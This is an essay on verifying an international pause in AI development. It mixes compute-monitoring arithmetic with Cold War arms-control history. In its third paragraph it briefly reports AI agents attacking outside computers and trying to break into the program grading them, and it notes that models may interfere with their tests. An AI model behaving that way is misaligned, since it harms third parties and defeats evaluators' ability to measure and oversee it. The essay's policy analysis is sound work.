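Inspectors can count chips without knowing how many there were last year, and two inspectors should get the same number. To measure how fast a company's AI is improving, they need access to its best internal model, a test of the model's abilities, and an earlier result to compare with. If the agreement limits only the progress that AI itself brings about, they must also separate that progress from what human researchers contribute.

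Small errors in the tests could delay detection for months. Suppose an agreement allows developers to gain 10 points a year on a capability index, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. The difference between two measurements has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so inspectors who wanted to be about 95% sure of a violation would need to measure a gain roughly 5.7 points above the limit. A developer improving at twice the permitted rate would take almost seven months to exceed the limit by that much. That delay is about as long as the average American lead over China in recent years.

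The models may interfere with the tests as well. The OpenAI agents that attacked other organisations' computers in 2026 also tried to break into the program that was grading them. A developer could also dispute any unwelcome result by arguing that the test measured the wrong thing, an argument that is much harder to make against a count of chips.

An agreement could instead limit the inputs to self-improvement, such as the compute a company may devote to AI research. Amodei concedes that companies might find ways round such limits. Inspectors would also have to determine which chips were used for research and which for serving customers, so they would still need people or tools inside the data centre. The 1963 nuclear test ban avoided a similar difficulty by leaving out underground tests, which nobody could reliably detect from a distance. A first agreement on AI might likewise have to cover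 chips and very large training runs but not the speed of research. It would then slow recursive self-improvement only to the extent that self-improvement depends on compute.

### How the window closes

Monitoring compute works well only while dangerous training runs need a lot of it. If better methods keep tripling the effectiveness of compute every year, as in Epoch AI's estimates, a result that now takes 10²⁶ operations will take 10²⁶ / 3ᵗ after t years. The last column of the table assumes that a training run lasts 100 days and that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

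| Years from now | Operations needed for the same result | Chips needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 120 |

Better chips would reduce the last column further. An agreement that banned runs above 10²⁶ operations would therefore have to lower its limit by about two-thirds every year to keep banning the same models. Each reduction would bring more data centres, companies and universities under inspection and make small breaches more serious. A few thousand missing chips might matter little now, but in three years they could be enough for a run that today takes 29,000.

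The same arithmetic gives a rough length for the window. Let D be the compute that a dangerous model would need with today's methods, M the smallest run that monitors can reliably detect, and g the yearly gain in efficiency. Monitoring of compute stops being enough after

t = ln(D/M) / ln(g) years.

If D is 10²⁸, M is 10²⁶ and g is 3, the window lasts about 4.2 years. If AI sped up research enough to raise efficiency tenfold a year, the window would last two years. Nobody knows D. If existing models are already dangerous, as Katja Grace believes, D may be no larger than M and this window may already have closed.

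The estimate could also be too pessimistic, since a pause that restricted researchers' experiments should slow the efficiency gains that make verification harder. This effect would be smaller if the pause allowed unlimited research on small models.

The spread of chips adds to the problem. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year and a new registry covers only new chips. The registry would cover half the stock after one year and seven-eighths after three, but the old chips would remain untracked. If they could support one run of a given kind today, they could support 27 in three years, when each run would need a twenty-seventh of the compute. Starting the registry a year later would double the untracked stock.

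Every strong model released openly before a pause makes the pause harder to verify. Anyone can copy these models, which makes them even harder to recover than chips, so a pause can only prevent new releases. A developer who starts with a released model can also build on the computation that went into it, so a limit on the size of new training runs covers less of the total computation.

### How it could widen

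Better monitoring would lengthen the window. By the formula above, being able to detect runs ten times smaller would add about 2.1 years if efficiency rises threefold a year, or one year if it rises tenfold.

The Cold War suggests two ways to get better monitoring. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. The United States wanted to inspect launch sites, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the United States had dropped that demand and the two sides agreed to limits. Coe and Vaynman credit this mainly to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the missiles' move into underground silos. Missiles and space rockets had used similar launch pads, so the move made it easy to tell them apart. The superpowers had built the silos to protect the missiles from attack, and easier verification was a side effect.

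For AI, governments could both develop better sensors and require companies to build data centres for existing services in a way that makes them visibly unsuitable for large training runs. The second approach would need agreement before construction, since rebuilding a data centre is expensive and its owners would resist. It would also make the data centres less flexible, which is a drawback if the pause is meant to be short.

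An AI inspector could also read a company's code and records, report only whether the company had complied, and then be erased. If both sides trusted it, it would come close to the ideal monitor in Coe and Vaynman's model, which reveals only whether a side has complied. But each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with it. It would also be odd to rely on an AI system's honesty to enforce a pause that people wanted because they couldn't trust AI systems. An older, weaker AI system that both sides had studied might be acceptable for narrow tasks such as comparing chip records with electricity use.

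The draft treaty notes that governments already monitor many private facilities continuously and that the IAEA increasingly supplements its inspections with surveillance technology. Developing the equivalent for AI will take time, though, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists tools on which research must start early if they are to work when governments need them. If such a tool takes three years to develop and efficiency keeps tripling every year, it will have to detect training runs 27 times smaller than those that matter today.

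## Why were some chances to stop an arms race missed?

Better monitoring doesn't help if neither side proposes an agreement. Twice during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could probably have policed a ban on a new weapon just by watching for each other's tests, but both times they built the weapon instead. In 1946 the Americans did propose putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign inspectors while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. Historians can read what American officials wrote to one another about these decisions, but they know much less about what Soviet leaders would have accepted, so it is hard to tell whether an agreement was ever possible.

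### The Baruch Plan

Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that in September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American science during the war, expected the American and British lead in atomic weapons to last three or four years at most. They argued that only international agreements to prevent secret research and surprise attacks could protect anyone from the larger bombs that would follow. Their estimate was about right, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

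Their thinking shaped a March 1946 report written mainly by Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. The encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan* explains that the report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to own the technology and promote its peaceful uses, rather than simply outlawing atomic weapons. This would have made cheating easier to recognise, because a country that mined uranium or ran a large reactor on its own would be breaking the rules, whatever purpose it claimed.

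President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations. In his speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), Baruch added a demand that violators face swift punishment that no veto could block. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then discuss controls. On 24 July he rejected the American plan. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which tells the story from the Russian side, stresses that the new authority would have decided by majority vote outside the Security Council, and that the United States could count on the majority. The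 United States also tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll that month, which probably made agreement harder.

The argument about the order of steps was about which side would have to trust the other. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its bomb project while the Americans kept their bombs, and then to rely on Washington to complete the last step. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. Either way, the side that moved first could not be sure the other would keep its promises. At the end of December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan still needed Soviet consent in the Security Council, so the vote did not bring it into effect.

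Historians disagree about whether a better offer would have succeeded. Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) calls the plan revolutionary, and it is hard to think of another country that has offered to give up a monopoly on such a powerful weapon. Others think the Americans asked for too much. A review of a history of nuclear decisions in The New York Review of Books points out that nobody seriously considered a more modest deal, which would have let the Soviet Union build bombs but limited how many each side could have and how they could use them.

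Evidence from Moscow supports the pessimists. The historian David Holloway notes that the Soviet bomb project was already a crash programme when the talks began. Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. A government that expected to have its own bomb within a few years had good reason to keep the talks going and sign nothing. A modest deal limiting the number of bombs might have suited Stalin better, but probably only after he had some of his own.

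Public attention was also fading by the time Baruch spoke. A week after his speech, and ten months after what it called the first shock of horror, The Spectator (1946) was discussing how to keep the subject before the public. The bombing of Hiroshima had been a very powerful focusing event, but the formal proposal had taken most of a year to prepare.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

On 23 September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Within two weeks Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American bomb programme, called for an intensive effort to build a hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to fuse light ones. Adding more of the cheap fuel makes the explosion larger, with no natural upper limit.

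The commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to go ahead. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) opposed an all-out effort to develop the weapon and hoped that the world could avoid it altogether. The members thought a concerted programme had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They disagreed about what the United States should promise.

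Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build it. If the Soviet Union built one anyway, they thought America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join in a pledge not to develop the weapon, and to make America's restraint depend on the Soviet response. Even without inspectors, they wrote, it was "highly probable" that existing instruments would detect preparations that had advanced as far as a test. Fermi told a government hearing in 1954 that one should "try to outlaw the thing before it was born" (reprinted in Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

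Fermi and Rabi's pledge depended on the need to test a hydrogen bomb. The whole committee accepted that theory alone could not show whether a design would work, and that no experiment short of a real explosion would add much confidence. A country might need several tests. It could do calculations in secret, but it could not rely on a bomb it had never tested, and the Americans had just shown that they could detect a Soviet nuclear test from outside the Soviet Union.

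The pledge would have had gaps. The same advisers strongly favoured "boosters", atomic bombs that use a little fusion to increase their power, and wanted to continue with them if tests planned for 1951 went well. Negotiators would have had to decide how much fusion made a weapon a hydrogen bomb, and a country could have slightly exceeded that limit and denied it. They could probably have drawn a workable line at very large explosions, since those were what made the hydrogen bomb new.

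The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission were divided over the hydrogen bomb, with three against an all-out programme to build it. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they told Truman that they could not settle the question themselves. He appointed a committee made up of the secretaries of state and defence and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, told Truman that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the bomb, and that American restraint would not stop others from building it. On 31 January 1950 he met the committee for seven minutes, asked whether the Russians could build it, was told that they could, and decided to go ahead.

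McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reviewed the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He thought Truman had given the right answer to the question his advisers put to him, which was whether the United States should forgo the hydrogen bomb on its own. But nobody presented the alternative of a mutual ban on hydrogen bomb tests. Bundy found no record that anyone even asked Fermi and Rabi to explain their proposal further.

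He gives several reasons. Truman insisted on secrecy and wanted to decide before a public debate could start, so there was no lobby for a test ban, while the bomb's supporters pressed their case hard in the Pentagon and Congress. Most of the advisers had also asked for unconditional restraint without giving a convincing reason why Moscow would follow. Secretary of State Dean Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant and could not see why it would.

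The failure of the Baruch Plan had made things worse. Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer had helped produce the American proposals of 1946 and had seen the Soviet Union reject them. Oppenheimer warned a colleague that any plan less binding than the existing American position would divide the government too much to influence the decision in time. The official American position on arms control therefore still required elaborate inspections that Moscow would not accept, even for a weapon that needed much less inspection.

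### The proposal to postpone the test, 1952

One more chance came before anyone tested a hydrogen bomb. In April 1952 the State Department set up a panel on disarmament, which Oppenheimer chaired and Bush joined. According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), Bush suggested on 6 May that the United States promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union gave the same assurance. He described this as a test of Soviet sincerity that required no inspection of Soviet territory.

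Bush's pledge was much simpler than the other ideas at the meeting. When one member asked about a general standstill in armaments, Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, replied that defining the categories would be extremely difficult. Nitze also thought the official American scheme of disclosure and verification could not be carried out without an armistice in Korea, where American and Chinese troops were fighting. The pledge avoided the problem of categories and did not need the scheme.

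The panel urged the government to postpone the first test, which was due on 1 November. Bush took the case privately to Acheson, but by then the project had so much technical success and political support that Acheson would not try to stop it. The timing was also awkward because a presidential election was due three days after the test. The State Department's *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (September 1952) treated any major new approach to disarmament as not feasible before the end of the year, and described the United States' position in the UN talks as already unusually favourable. Nobody asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of a ban. When someone suggested, for unrelated reasons, waiting until after the election, he objected to letting politics affect national security.

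The test went ahead on schedule. The device weighed about 80 tons and was useless as a weapon, and American planners expected to need about 18 more months before they could stockpile usable bombs. But the United States now knew that a hydrogen bomb could work. A ban on further tests would have kept the Soviet Union at a stage the Americans had already passed, so Moscow had much less reason to accept one. The first Soviet thermonuclear test came less than a year later.

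Strauss believed that a late start on thermonuclear weapons would have left the United States at the Soviet Union's mercy. Bundy prefers the analysis of the physicist Herbert York, who compared the two countries' actual tests. York concluded that even if the Americans had waited until the first Soviet thermonuclear test, they would have had plenty of time to build an equivalent weapon, protected in the meantime by a far larger stock of atomic bombs. Bundy finds this convincing on technical grounds but not on political ones, because a Soviet breakthrough after an American decision to abstain would have badly damaged any president. A mutual pledge would have been easier to defend at home, since the president could have pointed to a broken Soviet promise.

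Nobody knows how Stalin would have responded to a proposed ban. Bundy found no evidence that the Soviet government hesitated over its own programme, and he doesn't claim that it would readily have accepted a ban. He criticises the American and Soviet governments for never asking each other whether there was an alternative.

### Missiles with several warheads

In the 1960s American engineers developed multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile aim several warheads at different targets. They were a cheap way to add firepower, and the Pentagon also wanted them to overwhelm Soviet missile defences.

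Multiple warheads also made it more tempting to strike first. If each attacking missile carries n warheads, all aimed at different silos, and each warhead has a probability p of destroying the missile in its silo, the attacker destroys np missiles, on average, for each one it uses. If p is 0.6, an attacker with single warheads uses ten missiles to destroy six. With three warheads on each missile, the same ten destroy 18, and with eight they destroy 48. In 1969 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union might have 400 heavy missiles with eight warheads each, or 3,200 warheads, about three for each of America's 1,054 land-based missiles.

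Two countries that both fear missiles with several warheads could agree not to test them, and outsiders could check that promise because satellites or radar can observe a missile releasing its warheads in flight. Once the system works, a missile with three warheads in its silo looks much the same from above as a missile with one. Inspectors would then have to examine the missile itself, and the Soviet Union rejected on-site inspections.

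Violations of a test ban are also easier to detect when a country still needs many flights. Kieninger (2016) reports in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* that the United States had flown seven tests of its land-based version by June 1969 and had scheduled 21 more for the following year. Suppose a country needs all 28 flights, and monitors have a one-in-ten chance of recognising each one. If the ban begins before the first flight, the chance that every flight escapes notice is 0.9²⁸, or about 5%. If the country has already flown 25, the chance that the last three all escape notice is 0.9³, or about 73%. If it has finished testing, there may be nothing left to detect.

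A large AI training run, like a missile's flight test, is easier to detect than the finished product. But better methods keep reducing the computing power a run needs, which makes it harder to detect, whereas a missile test always needs a flight.

### How the ban failed

President Johnson and his secretary of state seemed willing to support a ban in 1968, but they avoided saying so while preparing for talks with Moscow because they expected the military to resist. The first American flight test took place on 16 August. A few days later Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not start. Richard Nixon, who won the election that November, had already told Moscow that he would not honour any agreement Johnson reached.

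Exploratory talks did not begin until November 1969, and the tests continued until then. Kieninger regards the first months of Nixon's presidency as a unique window, since the two sides were close to parity and the Americans had not finished testing. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, proposed that both countries "stop where we are", with no multiple warheads, no missile defences and no additional missile launchers. The Joint Chiefs objected that this meant trusting an unpredictable adversary. Nixon forbade Smith to present the proposal, or even to ask what the Soviet delegation thought of a ban on multiple warheads. The Soviet delegation didn't raise the subject either, and Smith wondered whether it was waiting for Congress to force the Americans to raise it.

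Congress tried to stop the arms race, but more senators evidently favoured restraint than were willing to withhold money to achieve it. In August 1969, the Senate fell one vote short of blocking a new missile defence system, in a vote that could have bound the president. In April 1970, it voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling for an immediate suspension of the deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons, but that resolution did not bind him.

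The White House responded to the pressure that month by offering Moscow a ban on testing and deploying multiple warheads, with on-site inspections. The ban would not have covered production. The Soviet delegation offered a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and included no inspections. Each proposal suited the side that made it, because the Americans had nearly finished testing and could have kept building warheads for storage, while the Soviet Union had not yet started its tests. Kieninger argues that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, designed the American offer to satisfy Congress and added the inspections to make sure that Moscow would refuse. The US government's own advisory committee on arms control complained that the offer could be criticized as unreasonable, and believed that American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspections on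 Soviet soil.

The United States finished its tests that summer. A ban limited to flight tests would now have constrained only the Soviet Union, which no longer found one acceptable. *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, an official Defense Department history, records that the agreements of May 1972 restricted missile defences but did not limit multiple warheads or the total number of warheads. Kissinger assured senators that the American lead in warheads would last throughout the five-year agreement on offensive weapons, even if the Soviet Union developed multiple warheads too.

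Soviet tests began about a year later, in the summer of 1973, and deployment followed in 1974. By then, Kissinger was trying to get the restraint he had earlier avoided. He proposed a freeze that would have stopped the Soviet Union from testing land-based missiles with multiple warheads while the United States kept its own. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, flatly rejected it. Kissinger privately called the American position so cynical that he was embarrassed to present it.

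### Did Moscow want a ban?

In Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, Kissinger wrote that the programme was the only new offensive one with funding at a time when the Soviet Union was rapidly building missiles. He also wrote that he and Nixon doubted Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American ones, and that the Soviet Union ignored American hints about discussing a ban. This last reason is hard to reconcile with Nixon's orders to his own delegation. Hints were also a poor way to gauge Soviet interest while the United States was finishing its tests.

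Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, is harsher in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016). He thinks Kissinger and the other main participants knew what would follow and accepted it, because hard-liners in both capitals thought multiple warheads were necessary. He does not think verification was the deciding problem. But he quotes William Hyland, a close colleague of Kissinger's, who called the refusal to ban multiple warheads the key decision of the talks but doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have forced the Pentagon to accept a ban and a sharp limit on missile defences, and then persuaded Moscow to agree.

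There is also a dispute about whether and when the window closed. Potter (1977) called it a "myth" that the time for an effective and verifiable ban had passed. A treaty signed in 1979 partly solved the verification problem by counting every missile of a type that had ever flown with multiple warheads as if it carried them. But that rule limited such missiles without banning them, and it too relied on watching flight tests. A ban after deployment would have required both countries to dismantle or convert hundreds of working missiles, a much bigger demand than leaving a test programme unfinished.

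### Was a deal ever available?

The table applies the three conditions for a window to each case.

| | Did the parties prefer joint restraint? | Could they check compliance? | Could someone bind them? | Was a deal available? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The Americans did, on their own terms. Stalin probably did not. | Only with inspectors whom Moscow would not admit | No. They disagreed about the veto and the new authority's powers. | Almost certainly not on the terms offered |
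| Hydrogen bomb test ban, 1949–1952 | Unknown. Neither government asked the other. | Probably, until the first test | Yes. Each government controlled its own tests. | Unlikely, but nobody can rule it out |
| Ban on multiple warheads, 1968–1970 | Johnson seemed to. Nixon did not. Moscow's view is unclear. | Probably, until the Americans finished testing | Yes, though the Pentagon would have resisted | Possible under Johnson, unlikely under Nixon |

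Capoccia judges a near miss by how close the decision-makers came to choosing differently. By that standard, the hydrogen bomb is a weak case, because no one presented Truman with the option of a mutual test ban. A ban on multiple warheads came somewhat closer, since an American president seemed to favour it and most senators later wanted a halt to deployment. But it would still have needed Soviet agreement, and the invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks until a less willing American administration had taken office.

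For both of these bans, the second and third conditions probably held for a while. The first was missing, or at least unknown, and neither government made much effort to find out whether the other would agree. Truman's advisers sensibly assumed that the Soviet Union was going ahead with the hydrogen bomb, but that did not settle whether Moscow would have stopped if the United States had stopped too. An offer in 1952 would have delayed the Americans by a few months at most if they had set a deadline for the reply. It would also have been politically risky, because Moscow could have used a long negotiation to catch up, and a president who waited would have taken the blame.

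## Why did other attempts to restrain an arms race succeed?

Some governments asked their rivals to stop, and the rivals agreed. The main naval powers stopped building battleships in 1922. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, and in 1972 the two superpowers limited their missile defences and froze their missile numbers. In all three cases, the rivals disliked what the race was doing to them, could see whether the others had stopped, and could still compete in some other way. An AI pause would only partly meet these conditions.

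### Battleships, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all faced pressure at home to avoid a new naval race. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* recounts that Senator William Borah led calls for arms control in the United States, where others wanted to spend money on domestic projects rather than warships. In Japan, moderates feared that a naval race would burden the economy. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that a treaty would shrink the American fleet as well as Japan's.

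On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington with an unusually specific offer (Harding and Hughes, 1921). The United States would scrap 15 capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) that it was still building and had already spent more than $330 million on. Hughes also named the ships that Britain and Japan should give up. The Spectator (1921) put the total for the three countries at 66, which would leave Britain with 22 capital ships, the United States with 18 and Japan with 10. None of the three would build another for ten years.

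Hughes refused to settle for slowing the race. He argued that each country's building programme provoked another's, so "if competition continues, its regulation is impracticable". This reasoning favours a pause over a slowdown. He also limited the armaments talks to five powers and left the French and Italian quotas for later, so the main terms needed the consent of only three governments. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, his offer became an "anchor" for the rest of the bargaining.

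The hardest question was Japan's share. Hughes proposed a ratio of 5:5:3 for the American, British and Japanese fleets, and Japan wanted seven-tenths of the American tonnage instead of six-tenths. On 28 November Tokyo cabled its delegation that it could accept 5:5:3 if pressed. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, a small American codebreaking office run by Yardley read the cable on 2 December. Hughes kept pressing, and Japan gave way about a week later.

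The codebreaking probably mattered less than its fame suggests. Hughes learned from the intercepted cable how far he could push Japan, but the stakes were small. With the American ceiling at 500,000 tons, the difference between allowing Japan six-tenths and seven-tenths of that was 50,000 tons, or less than two ships of the largest size allowed. Japan also evidently wanted a deal before anyone read its instructions, since Tokyo's cable said it wanted to avoid a clash with Britain and America.

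In return for accepting a smaller fleet, Japan got a promise from Britain and the United States not to strengthen their bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan's navy dominant there. Hughes could make this concession because he expected Congress to refuse to pay for stronger bases anyway, as The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* explains.

The treaty, signed in February 1922, had gaps. Hughes proposed no limit on naval aircraft because some commercial aircraft were easy to adapt for naval use. He had also proposed limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but the delegates could not agree on them, according to the encyclopedia entry *Washington Naval Conference*. The navies began to compete in cruisers instead. A conference on the smaller ships failed in 1927, but another succeeded in London in 1930.

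By then the deal was losing support in Japan. A younger group of naval officers had always resented the lower ratio, the Depression hit the country hard, and military extremists murdered several politicians they thought too weak. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936, after its limits had lasted almost 15 years. They ended because the new decision-makers in Tokyo wanted a bigger navy more than they feared a bigger American one.

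### The testing moratorium, 1958–1961

Nuclear tests harmed people who had no part in the arms race. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons, almost twice what its designers expected. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and the radiation contributed to the death of one of them. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958, and describe how fear of fallout built a worldwide movement against them. President Eisenhower was sympathetic, and complained in 1958 that the case for more testing "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future".

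In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests. Before committing to a halt, Eisenhower wanted to know whether anyone could detect violations, so the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union sent scientists to Geneva to study the question. The scientists concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two countries did too. All three rushed through some last tests in September and October, and the moratorium began in November.

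The experts had left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when inspectors could visit a suspicious site. American underground tests that autumn also cast doubt on the experts' technical findings, because they seemed to show that many more earthquakes than expected could be mistaken for bombs. When the Americans presented the new data in January 1959, the Soviet delegation called it a diversion. The Soviet scientists were right to doubt the data, because US Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. The analysts' work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. Governments that want to pause AI could avoid a similar dispute by letting both sides' scientists examine the data that inspections depend on.

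Even so, by the spring of 1960 the negotiators had narrowed their differences to the number of inspections a year and the length of a further moratorium on small underground tests. Their leaders could have settled both at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed.

The moratorium lasted another 16 months without a treaty. On 31 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb the next day. American analysts first estimated its yield at about 150 kilotons. The United States was much less prepared. Its first test, on 15 September, produced only 2.6 kilotons, although Kennedy had asked for a bigger explosion than the Soviet one. In October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb.

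The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Averaged over the period from November 1958 to the end of 1962, that is at least 48 tests a year, compared with about 39 a year from 1953 to 1958. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure includes British tests and excludes underground ones, but it suggests that the burst of testing after the moratorium fully made up for the tests the moratorium had prevented. Critics of an AI pause expect this kind of catch-up from overhang, but AI Impacts found few examples of it when it searched other technologies. However, the number of tests doesn't measure progress, and the Berlin crisis would probably have led to more testing anyway.

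### The Cuban crisis and the treaty of 1963

The text that became the test ban was drafted before the Cuban missile crisis, which people usually credit for the ban. On 27 August 1962, about seven weeks before American officials discovered the missiles, the United States and Britain gave the Soviet Union two draft treaties. One banned all nuclear tests and relied on inspections. The other was a fallback that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where instruments could detect them from a distance. The Soviet Union rejected both. Eisenhower had offered a version of the limited ban in 1959, and the West had refused a Soviet version in 1961 that included an open-ended moratorium on underground tests.

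In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war and made their leaders much keener on a test ban. Glenn Seaborg, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, recalled that afterwards Kennedy was "more passionately devoted to arms control than any president I have known" (quoted by the Nuclear Museum). But the two sides still disagreed about inspections. Khrushchev offered two or three a year, and the Soviet side would not go above three. The Americans asked for eight to ten, though Kennedy privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five.

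Khrushchev had a reason to refuse inspections even if the Soviet Union never cheated on the ban. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts this kind of refusal. Kennedy's critics thought even a strict verification system would miss violations. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, remembered military men arguing that the Soviet Union could cheat by testing behind the moon.

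Until late spring Khrushchev also rejected the limited ban. Secret letters between the leaders helped change his mind, as did a speech on 10 June 1963 in which Kennedy praised peace and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as others refrained. On 2 July Khrushchev called for a ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and agreed on a text within days, and the three governments signed it on 5 August. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, which was about to test its first bomb. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate Beijing as the country that refused to cooperate.

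Neither the Cuban missile crisis nor the draft of a limited test ban was enough by itself to produce a treaty. Both sides had the limited draft in August 1962, before the crisis, and did not sign it. The crisis then increased interest in both the limited and the comprehensive drafts, but only the limited one, which needed no inspectors, became a treaty. The crisis gave the leaders a stronger motive, and earlier work on detection had already shown which ban they could police. It is harder to say how much the crisis mattered compared with China or Kennedy's speech, since nine months passed between the crisis and the treaty.

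The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty did little to slow the development of nuclear weapons. Burr and Montford write that it made underground tests routine. McNamara had told Kennedy that an atmospheric ban would let the United States go on testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty in return for promises about testing and monitoring. The US government kept ships, aircraft and laboratories ready to resume atmospheric tests, which had cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion by 1993. France and China never signed, and together they exploded more than 70 bombs in the atmosphere after 1963.

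The treaty did work as a remedy for fallout, though. None of the three original parties resumed atmospheric testing, and the treaty has outlasted the Soviet Union.

### Missile defences and missiles, 1972

Anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems are supposed to shoot down incoming missiles. If one side builds them, the other has a reason to build more missiles to get through them, and the first side then wants more defences. Kissinger gave this as a reason for the ABM Treaty when he defended it to Congress in June 1972. A limit on defences would also reduce the incentive to deploy offensive missiles.

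Neither side was sure such defences would work, which helped. In August 1970 the CIA reported that the Soviet Union had cut back its plans for defending Moscow, probably because it recognised that a large enough attack could overwhelm or exhaust the system. Nixon wanted 12 defence sites, but many members of Congress disliked the cost, the technical problems and the prospect of another arms race, which is why the Senate nearly blocked the programme in 1969.

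*The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) shows how Nixon's offer then limited his choices. In April 1970 American negotiators proposed that each side defend only its capital against missiles. Burr thinks Nixon and Kissinger may have expected Moscow to refuse, which would have made it easier to ask Congress for more missile-defence sites. But the Soviet delegation was interested, and the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, feared that the news would leak and that Congress would refuse to pay for defences the Soviet Union was willing to do without. Kissinger had wanted to trade the American system for limits on Soviet missiles, but it became a weaker bargaining chip as support for it in Congress faded.

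The two governments signed the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement on missiles on 26 May 1972, after two and a half years of talks. The treaty allowed each side two sites and 200 interceptors, a limit they cut in 1974 to one site and 100 interceptors. It also banned missile defences based at sea, in the air or in space. In the interim agreement, they promised not to build new silos for long-range missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Each side could check most of this by satellite. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* notes that researchers had worked hard to find ways of verifying a deal without access to the other side's territory. Each government also promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide things from it.

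The two forces were roughly equal overall but so different that they were hard to compare. The Soviet Union had more missiles, and the United States was ahead in fitting several warheads to each one. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) prepared officials for the criticism that the deal ratified Soviet superiority, because Moscow could catch up on warheads while Washington could not catch up on missile numbers. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, says that the interim agreement did not limit warheads and that the continuing growth in their number seriously undercut the agreement's value.

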